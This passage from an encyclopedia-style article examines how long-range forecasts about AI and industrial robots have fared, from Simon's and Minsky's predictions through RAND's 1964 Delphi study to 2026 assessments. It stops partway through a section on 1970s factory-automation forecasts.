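# Why long-range forecasts of AI have failed, from industrial robots to machine learning

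## The usual history, from factory robots to large language models

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that aims to get machines to do things people use intelligence for, such as proving theorems, recognizing objects or holding a conversation. Researchers, executives and outside observers have forecast its course since the 1950s. Many of their forecasts were long-range, meaning they concerned events ten or more years away. The best known are about human-level AI, loosely a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Most early forecasters expected human-level AI much too soon, but many in the 2020s underestimated how fast AI would improve.

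### The standard chronology

Popular histories of AI often start in a factory. In 1961 General Motors put a mechanical arm called Unimate to work at a plant in New Jersey. It was the first industrial robot, meaning a programmable machine, such as an arm, that does physical work in a factory.

AI research already had its name by then, from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. From the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs reason with rules and symbols written by people. The field had great prestige. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2023) points out that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI specialists who favored the symbolic approach.

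In the 1970s, programs that did well on small, simplified problems failed on larger ones, and some governments cut their support. Many accounts call 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, a period when funding and interest fell after AI had failed to meet high expectations. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, symbolic programs that apply specialists' if-then rules to one narrow field, such as the diagnosis of blood infections. The market for these systems collapsed at the end of the decade, and a second winter followed.

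Machine learning, which means fitting programs to data instead of writing their rules by hand, gained ground in the 1990s and 2000s. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when one such network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large language models are deep-learning systems trained to predict text, and OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public in late 2022. Developers have since trained these models to reason through a problem before answering, and have turned them into agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

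Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In the third report, published on November 10, 2026, the panel attributes the main advances since 2021 to scaling, the practice of building systems with ever more computing power and data. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel finds that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, fields that people had believed were beyond its reach. The panel also forecasts that data and affordable computing power for scaling will run short, so smarter algorithms and longer reasoning will matter more. The panel also warned that its findings would already be outdated when they reached readers, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

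### What a forecast has to state

To be scored properly, a forecast has to state a date, a probability and an event that observers could later agree had or had not happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A single score means little, since events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten, but the average over many forecasts begins to separate skill from luck.

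Few of the famous early statements about AI meet this standard. Luke Muehlhauser traced many of them to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicting in 1957 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind “in a visible future”, without giving a date. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be “substantially solved” within a generation, which gives a rough date but leaves open what would count as a solution. A decade later John McCarthy, who had coined the field's name, told a reporter that it would take “five to 500 years”, a range so wide that almost nothing in his readers' lifetimes could have counted against it. In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 computer scientists were asked for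 dates but apparently not how confident they were. Such answers can still be marked right or wrong after the date has passed, but the marks can't reflect how sure each person was.

Forecasts are also easy to confuse because some predict what a machine will be able to do, others what people will use it for, and others how it will affect the economy. These changes can happen years apart.

The best early example is Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", which is usually quoted as a failed forecast of total automation. In the original, that sentence begins with "technologically" and the next begins with "economically". Simon went on to argue from comparative advantage that machines would take the work where their lead over people was greatest, and people would keep the work where it was smallest, even if machines could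 do all of it. He expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. That seems too generous, because in another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes, Simon expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". His bold forecast of what machines would be able to do was badly wrong, but his forecast of how they would be used was much more modest and did not include mass unemployment.

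The same distinction matters in 2026. The AI100 panel, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, describes general-purpose AI tools as an everyday reality for millions of people but finds no sign of their economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Constantin quotes the panel as concluding that “AI is not yet paying its way.” Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice* quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who told a Stanford conference the same month that he had never seen “such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground”. Even a forecast of “economic effect” is too vague unless it names a measure. By the panel's account, investment in data centers and chips is supporting parts of the US economy, and the chipmaker Nvidia produced more than 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025. A forecaster who said in 2021 that AI would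 affect the economy within five years would be right about spending on AI but, on the panel's evidence, wrong about the returns from using it.

### Robots and AI began apart

The first link in the usual chronology is weak because Unimate owed nothing to AI research. George Devol applied for the patent behind it in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth meeting. The arm moved through a series of positions that an operator had recorded in advance, and it had no model of its surroundings and no way to reason about them. It most closely resembled machine tools, such as the milling machine that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran from punched tape in 1952. The engineering problem in both cases was machine control, which meant moving a motor or a hydraulic cylinder to a commanded position, measuring the error, and correcting it.

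Factory arms handled real metal but could not reason, whereas the founders of AI wrote programs that reasoned about objects that did not exist. *Neurons Spike Back*, by the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), describes how symbolic researchers did all they could to keep the sensory world out of their programs. They worked on chess, geometry theorems and simulated tables of toy blocks. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert called such a simplified setting “a fairyland”.

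The two lines did meet briefly, mostly in university and defense laboratories. In the late 1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that used symbolic planning to move between rooms. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024) recounts how Peter Hart, one of the project's leading researchers, made his name in expert systems after the defense money for the robot ran out. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's research council. He supported both practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed paying for a new science of machine intelligence that would unite them.

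AI and robotics came together a second time in 1983, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, chose self-driving vehicles as a test case for a large new AI program. DARPA gave up the main vehicle at the end of 1987, but related work at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving research. University teaching joined the two subjects more firmly. The first model curriculum of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), from 1968, had an optional course on "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming", with no mention of robots in the title. In 1988, 27 years after industrial robots began work, a task force listed "artificial intelligence and robotics" as one of nine core areas of computer science.

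Neural networks also developed outside AI, and for a long time in opposition to it. They descend from cybernetics, the study in the 1940s and 1950s of machines that adjust themselves by feedback. McCarthy later said that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. Cardon and colleagues searched a large database of scientific publications for terms typical of symbolic AI and of neural networks, then compared how often other researchers cited the papers they found. Symbolic work was cited more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural-network work has been cited more since the mid-1990s. They also mapped the hundred authors cited most in papers on "artificial intelligence", who fell into two clusters, one for each camp. The exact crossover date depends on the search terms, since a paper on neural networks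 that used none of them would not be counted, but the choice of terms would not easily explain the division into two communities.

Elaine Rich's widely used 1983 introduction to AI dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt to use them had met with any success. The people who kept working on them called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Haigh notes that only in the last few years has "artificial intelligence" come to mean mainly their methods. The computer scientist Michael Jordan, quoted by Cardon and colleagues, has joked that Wiener's program won "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

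If the factory arm and the neural network have a common origin, it is control engineering. Wiener's best-known device predicted the path of an aircraft for anti-aircraft guns and corrected itself from its own errors, and the MIT laboratory behind the punched-tape milling machine had spent the war working on controlling guns. The symbolic programs that come between them in the usual chronology belong to a different tradition. Someone in 1975 who read the leading AI researchers to find out where "AI" was going would therefore have learned little about factory robots or neural networks.

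### Were there two AI winters?

Historians largely agree about the slump that began in the late 1980s. They disagree about the one before it.

The case for an AI winter beginning in about 1973 rests on cuts in government funding. After Lighthill's report, Britain ended support for AI at all but two universities, and DARPA reduced its spending on AI at about the same time. Disappointed expectations explain only part of these cuts. According to Haigh, the research council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending funding for one controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh. In 1973, the US Congress barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. The rule affected much more than AI, and Congress adopted it because many people during the Vietnam War thought the armed forces had too much influence over universities.

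Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a long history of the field, saw the same years differently. According to Muehlhauser, Nilsson called the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 “boomtimes” because the promise of useful applications kept up total funding from government and industry. Danny Hillis's recollections support both views. He found MIT's AI laboratory in “explosive growth” when he arrived as a first-year student in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the demonstrations had not scaled up and the problems looked harder.

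Haigh looked at membership in the ACM's special interest group for AI, which was the main channel for news and research abstracts in the 1970s. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, supposedly the depth of the AI winter, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also checked how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in English-language books. Its use stopped growing in the mid-1960s, usually described as a golden age, and grew steadily through the 1970s.

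Membership figures are limited evidence, because joining an interest group takes little commitment, and some of the new members worked in other fields and merely thought AI might become relevant to them. The figures also don't measure research budgets. But an AI winter means a fall in interest as well as in funding, and by this measure interest did not fall.

Many accounts include a first winter partly because of who lost funding. From 1964 to 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the defense research agency granted for AI research, a figure that Cardon and colleagues take from an earlier study. Any cut hurt those laboratories most. Their members were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field. Haigh adds that the dates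 1974 to 1980 come more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from scholarly history.

The field kept growing in the 1970s, but its members stopped promising its original goal of human-level AI, and that change matters most for the study of forecasts. The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to middle 1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. He found few experts who still discussed it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973.

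Even the second winter depended partly on what research was called and where it was done. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their 1980s peak. Over much of the same period, research on neural networks was overtaking symbolic work under other names, and in South Korea, publications and funding for AI itself rose. Haigh's next column, *Between the Booms* (2024), argues that loss of faith in the formerly dominant approaches made room for new ones.

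The dispute matters for the common argument that AI has twice been through hype and collapse, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. The optimism of the 1960s was about what machines would be able to do. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about the commercial use of programs for narrow tasks, and that forecast failed largely because companies found the programs expensive to maintain. Because these were different mistakes, they are a poor basis for predicting that today's forecasts will fail too.

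### How hindsight tidies the past

Writers of a history know how it turned out, and they choose their episodes accordingly. The story of the term “AI winter” is an example. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, while expert-system companies were multiplying, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a possible scenario for the next five years in which the military's vehicles failed to drive, Japan's great computing project led nowhere, the startups closed, and everyone hurriedly renamed their research. He said that some people called this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Much of this came true, and Haigh writes that events unfolded “just as described”. The warning now reads like a prophecy, although McDermott had offered it as a worst case and called it unlikely.

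The failure of expert systems was hard to predict, though it looks inevitable now. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and which companies began to sell at about the same time. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both had impressive prototypes, startups with close ties to universities, and eventually Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard in almost every large business and made Oracle rich. Expert systems became a cautionary tale, because programs meant to replace experts turned out to need new experts to maintain them. Someone choosing between the two in 1983 would have had little to go on, and a history that mentions only the failure leaves out how similar they looked.

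Few people predicted the path from the image contest of 2012 to language models and agents, though from late 2026 it too looks like a steady climb that anyone could have projected. The AI100 panel writes, in Smith's summary, that even five years ago hardly anyone predicted where AI would be today, and that at the current pace the next five years should be just as surprising. Errors were also common over much shorter spans. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly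 too optimistic. Todd's own projections, published in March 2025, were also too low, although critics had accused him of repeating company hype.

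## What was predicted between 1957 and 2012, and how it scored

Accounts of failed AI forecasts tend to repeat the same few quotations. Most are genuine and were badly wrong. Some are repeated without an important qualification, and Marvin Minsky denied saying the boldest one.

### Four predictions for 1967

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the following year. The two had helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that by then a computer would write music that critics accepted as having “considerable aesthetic value”, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of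 statements about how programs behave. Muehlhauser quotes the predictions about chess and music, and takes them as a sign that Simon expected very general AI within a few decades.

None of the four predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to score. In 1967 the best programs were playing in amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so the prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten.

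The score for mathematics depends on which theorems count as important. A reasonable candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. A theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory proved it in 1996, almost thirty years after the deadline.

The music prediction is harder to judge because Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, would have to approve. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) reports that researchers could already generate short pieces of music by 1964, three years before the deadline. But no computer piece had a good reputation among critics in 1967. The psychology prediction was right about the direction of the field, since many psychologists began to describe thinking as information processing, but only a minority of them wrote their theories as programs.

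Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do “any work that a man can do” by 1980 was also wrong. His economic forecast in the same passage, that people would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, did better. He also expected people to do less of an organization's daily work and more maintenance of the system that did it, and he admitted that all this rested on “some armchair analysis”. In 1980 people did still hold the jobs he had expected them to keep, but because machines could not do the work. He had thought machines would be able to do it but would be more useful elsewhere.

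### Dates from Good and Minsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in the field's early years, and he changed them over time. In 1959 he guessed that “a really useful artificial brain” would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought likely.

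In 1962 he explained how it might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, engineers could then match a human baby, and with a little more, the baby Isaac Newton. They could educate this machine and have it design a better and cheaper one, and science would advance explosively. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

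By 1965, I. J. Good was saying only that an “ultraintelligent machine”, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was “more probable than not” before the end of the century. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, plus or minus ten years. That was 24 years away, compared with 16 years in his 1962 forecast.

All of Good's dates have passed, but he was unusual in giving odds, a margin of error and a definition. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his 1965 forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. Because he hedged, that is much better than the 1 he would have scored for certainty, though worse than the 0.25 he would have scored for saying 50%.

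Minsky was vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but the "may" makes it hard to call him wrong. His 1967 forecast was firmer. He predicted success within a generation, with "few compartments of intellect" left outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation. The forecast would look much better if he had allowed sixty years.

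Some of Minsky's contemporaries noticed that his predictions had no dates. At a panel discussion in 1961, he bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person with proper programming, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, “These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?”

### The *Life* article

The most often repeated forecast comes from *Life* magazine of November 20, 1970. In an article about the Stanford robot Shakey, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in three to eight years" we would have "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach the level of genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable a little optimistic, and that many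 of them asked for 15 years.

Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was “made up”. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing “Ronald”, and wrongly claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to another historian, it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

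Minsky's account also has gaps. He recalled agreeing in 1970 with John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing this view is from 1981, and he found no surviving copy of the rebuttal. Still, Minsky had allowed a whole generation in his own 1967 book, and Darrach's careless reporting is poor evidence that he had since cut this to eight years at most. It is safer to leave the quotation out of Minsky's record, though many writers have included it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Darrach's article as its example of the view that AI is "just around the corner".

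### What larger groups expected

The best evidence of what less famous specialists thought in the 1960s comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds that RAND had invented to keep persuasive or eminent members from swaying a group. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. One of the six panels dealt with automation.

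Panel members answered by post and never met as a group. In the first of four rounds, they suggested developments that might come within fifty years. In the second, they divided 100 percentage points among a series of future periods for each development. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each person thought the event had an even chance of happening, then took the median. In the last two rounds, Gordon and Helmer told the panel where most answers lay and asked anyone who differed strongly to explain why.

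The table gives the automation panel's median forecasts for events that involve AI or robots. Gordon and Helmer listed the events in date order, and a range means the event is listed between two others with those dates.

| Event | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–1979 | On time; the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About forty years late |
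| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Did not happen on that scale |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Too vague to score |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Worked in research programs, with little routine use |
| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Missed |
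| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Missed; machines could not take such tests as printed until the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Missed |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Missed |

The panel's predictions were most accurate about storing and finding information, and least accurate about tasks that required a machine to understand language or move about in the world.

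The forecast about IQ tests shows how a Delphi survey can produce agreement. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they explained that comprehending meant only being able to respond to questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams. Between the last two rounds the median forecast moved from 1995 to 1990, and the date by which three quarters of the panel expected such a machine moved from 2025 to 2000. At least part of this agreement must have come from asking an easier question.

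The panels were also too confident. For events they expected by 2000, the date by which they were 90% sure was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave even odds. At that ratio, an even chance by 1990, 26 years away, implied a 90% chance by about 2011, when there was still no machine that could pass the test.

In RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts automated translation among the predictions that came true, without mentioning that the experts expected it in the 1970s. She does judge the population forecast by its date, faulting the study for expecting 8 billion people by 2100 when there were already 7.8 billion. By the same standard, translation would have been one of the study's clear failures.

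In the 1972 survey, eight years after the RAND study, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers to reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (The figures add to 101 because of rounding.) The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so the most cautious and largest group did best. Nearly three quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had in 1960. The survey doesn't show whether they would have given the same answers in the 1960s, before the early programs had run into trouble.

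### Forecasts that held up

In 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider predicted that people and computers would work in partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. This was one of the most successful forecasts of the period, and it is a fair description of how scientists, engineers and office workers used computers for the next sixty years.

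Licklider deserves credit for predicting what people would do with computers, but not for his dates. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but that the 15 “may be 10 or 500”, a range as wide as McCarthy's.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was cautious about AI for technical reasons. In 1961 he pointed out that computers were good at long calculations but poor at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could describe. Modern neural networks fit that description well, although they run on fairly conventional chips. In 1963 he correctly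 predicted that simulated nerve networks would produce no spectacular results for a decade or two, and that first-rate translation would need some notion of meaning. He thought machines smarter than people were “a long way in the future”, if they came at all.

The novelist Isaac Asimov also did well. In August 1964 he wrote that robots would “neither be common nor very good in 2014” (quoted in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet*, 2014). The best he expected was a large, clumsy, slow-moving robot housemaid on show at a world's fair. Scientific American (2014) credits him with foreseeing self-driving cars, video calls and household robots that do a single job.

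These three forecasts have little in common except their modest claims about what machines would do by themselves. They are easy to pick out in hindsight, so a fair test would have to include all the cautious forecasts of the time, even those that people have forgotten because they were dull.

### Ninety-five dates

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to count predictions instead of relying on such examples. Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organization concerned with advanced AI. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

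Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the 50% date if there was one, the midpoint of a range, and the median answer from a group of experts. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts for AI a little below human level or far above it. He had to use his judgment to date phrases such as “during this century”. The procedure is open and easy to repeat, but it can distort a forecast. For example, it would turn McCarthy's “five to 500 years”, from 1977, into a prediction for 2229.

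Armstrong and Sotala found that experts disagreed widely, and their dates often differed by fifty years. They rejected the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. They found some support for another popular joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 forecasts (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Fifteen forecasts had already failed by 2012, and their dates were spread in much the same way.

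They concluded that AI experts show no sign of predicting the arrival of human-level AI better than non-experts do. Their explanation was that people become good at judgments when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever had such feedback on these predictions.

This conclusion goes somewhat further than the count supports. Eighty of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could compare the two groups' accuracy. The count shows that experts and non-experts placed AI about equally far ahead, which could happen even if one group had much better reasons. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge this, and call the cluster among experts weak evidence. The disagreement among experts is more damaging, because when their dates are fifty years apart, most of them must be far off, whichever date turns out to be right.

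### Who gives a date, and who is remembered

The larger problem is where the 95 forecasts came from. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts by individuals, from a later version of the same collection, by author. He counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, not 65. The 29 is probably a misprint for 19, because he also says that the three named groups make up about 70% of the total, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the same study on the site of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), still gives 29.

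Either way, the sample is narrow. The Singularity Institute paid for the search, one of its founders belonged to the futurists' mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, in machine learning for example, would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. The collection has only three forecasts made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computer power. We can therefore learn a lot from the collection about futurists around 2000 but very little about the AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s.

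Even a perfect search would find only people who chose to give a date. Most early papers on AI say nothing about how fast the field would move. Muehlhauser thinks many of the people who wrote them may have been more skeptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to say so in print. A researcher who expects human-level AI in twenty years can write an exciting article about it, while one who has no idea when it will come usually writes about something else.

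The need for funding had a similar effect. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Armstrong and Sotala describe a more personal incentive to forecast AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Such a forecast makes the forecaster's own work sound important but is unlikely to fail while they still have a career to lose. Their count is consistent with this motive but can't establish it, since "twenty years" is also a convenient round number. Non-experts, most of whom had no research career to protect, favored the same span.

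Later writers have also been selective about what they repeat. They quote Simon's clause about machines doing any work a man can do and leave out the sentence about comparative advantage. They repeat Darrach's version of what Minsky said and forget Pierce and Shannon. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine “in a decade”, but Muehlhauser found no forecast from the time in McCarthy's own words.

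The record still supports the claim that several of AI's founders were badly overconfident, but it is much weaker evidence about what the typical researcher believed. McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth meeting had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than its founders had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that a few hours with Simon and Minsky might have persuaded him at the time, but that after a week or more of study he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique.

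### Why most long-range forecasts can't be scored

In a second study, Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been in any field. He could learn little from these forecasts, including those about AI.

The first obstacle to scoring these forecasts is their wording. A 1967 forecast that the European Economic Community would have 370,000 megawatts of a certain kind of generating capacity in 2000 is easy to check. RAND's forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder, because wide access could mean thousands of users, millions or billions, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for changes that were bound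 to be gradual.

Summaries can make a forecast vaguer. Open Philanthropy cites, as another example of vagueness, RAND's statement that by 2000 automation would have advanced to “sophisticated, high-IQ machines”, and asks whether a machine that was good at IQ tests and nothing else would count. It would under the RAND panel's own definition, which was a test with a passing score. Gordon and Helmer left that test out when they wrote their picture of the year 2000.

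Strict grading of vague statements leads to odd results. Open Philanthropy commissioned an outside study of more than 400 old forecasts, and the graders treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that space-tracking stations would have in 1985, and the graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Lenient grading can be just as misleading. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but the programmer Dan Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%. Luu also tried to grade Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, two best-selling futurists, and found most of their predictions too vague to score.

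Even clearly worded forecasts would be hard to score, because most long-range forecasters state no probabilities. A fair score also depends on how hard the questions were, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple trend line or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies, or with their funders, had ever systematically checked the forecasts afterward.

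## Industrial robots and the automated factory that was forecast for 1990

Forecasts about industrial robots are easier to check than most early AI forecasts. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers, economists and stock analysts predicted how many robots American factories would have in 1990, and a trade association later published a count. Nearly all the predictions were too high, and most were at least twice the actual number. Robots could already do much of the work the forecasters had in mind, but far fewer factories than expected found the machines worth buying.

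### How the Unimate worked

After applying for his patent in 1954, George Devol set up a company called Unimation with Joseph Engelberger to build the robot that became the Unimate. Accounts disagree about when it started work at General Motors (GM). Smithsonian Magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans* puts it on the factory floor in 1959. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* gives 1961 for a robot that unloaded a die-casting press in Trenton, New Jersey. According to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, Devol sold the first Unimate in 1960 and it went to GM in 1961. The 1959 robot was therefore probably a prototype on trial, and the 1961 robot the first that GM bought. Full-scale production began only in 1966, after years of field tests.

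An operator set up a job by leading the arm through it once while the controller recorded the position of every joint at each stopping point. This was still the usual method in 1979, when a working group described it at a workshop of the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory. The original Unimate stored the recording on a magnetic drum and used hydraulic pressure to move the arm, according to Guinness World Records' *First industrial production robot*.

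During production, the controller read the first set of positions from the drum and compared it with signals from encoders, which measured where each joint was. It used pressurized oil to move the joints until the measured positions matched the recorded ones. The gripper then opened or closed, and the controller read the next set. After the last set, it returned to the first. Switches connected these robots to the machines around them so that an arm would, for example, wait until a press had opened.

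The encoders measured the arm's position, but the robot had no sensor to detect the part it was handling. Most robots still lacked one twenty years later. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, a study for an employment research institute in Michigan, explain that a robot could not tell whether it was holding the right part. If a part was the wrong size or arrived in the wrong position, the robot failed.

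Die casting suited such a machine well. A press forces molten metal into a steel mold, and the mold fixes where the part is and which way it faces, so the arm can reach for the same spot every time. Spot welding, which joins metal sheets at a series of points, needed more preparation. Evans, Albus and Barbera (1978), in *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop*, describe how car makers first made enough welds to hold a body together. Jigs, clamps or a carefully timed production line then held the body in an exact position while robots made the remaining welds. A welding robot cost $60,000 to $65,000 at the time, and the equipment that put the work in a known position cost another $20,000 to $25,000.

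Other kinds of welding were much harder to prepare for. In arc welding, which fuses large steel plates along a seam, the gap between the plates varied with how they were cut. The heat could also warp a long plate so that the seam moved by inches during the weld. A human welder could adjust to these changes, but a robot replaying recorded movements could not. Assembly was harder still, and in 1977 researchers from four large manufacturers agreed that nobody yet sold a suitable robot for it. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) describes picking a standard part out of a bin as trivially easy for a person but extremely difficult for a robot.

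### The forecasts

The boldest forecasts were about whole factories. In 1975 Eugene Merchant, of the machine-tool company Cincinnati Milacron, reported on a Delphi survey by an international association of production engineers. The experts reached good agreement on 94 future events, 24 of which pointed to a fully automatic factory well before the end of the century. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes the three main ones. The median forecast was that software to automate and optimize every step in making a part would be widely used by 1980, and that a central computer would run complete plants by 1985. The experts also expected that by 1990 more than half of new machine tools would belong to systems that moved parts automatically between machines.

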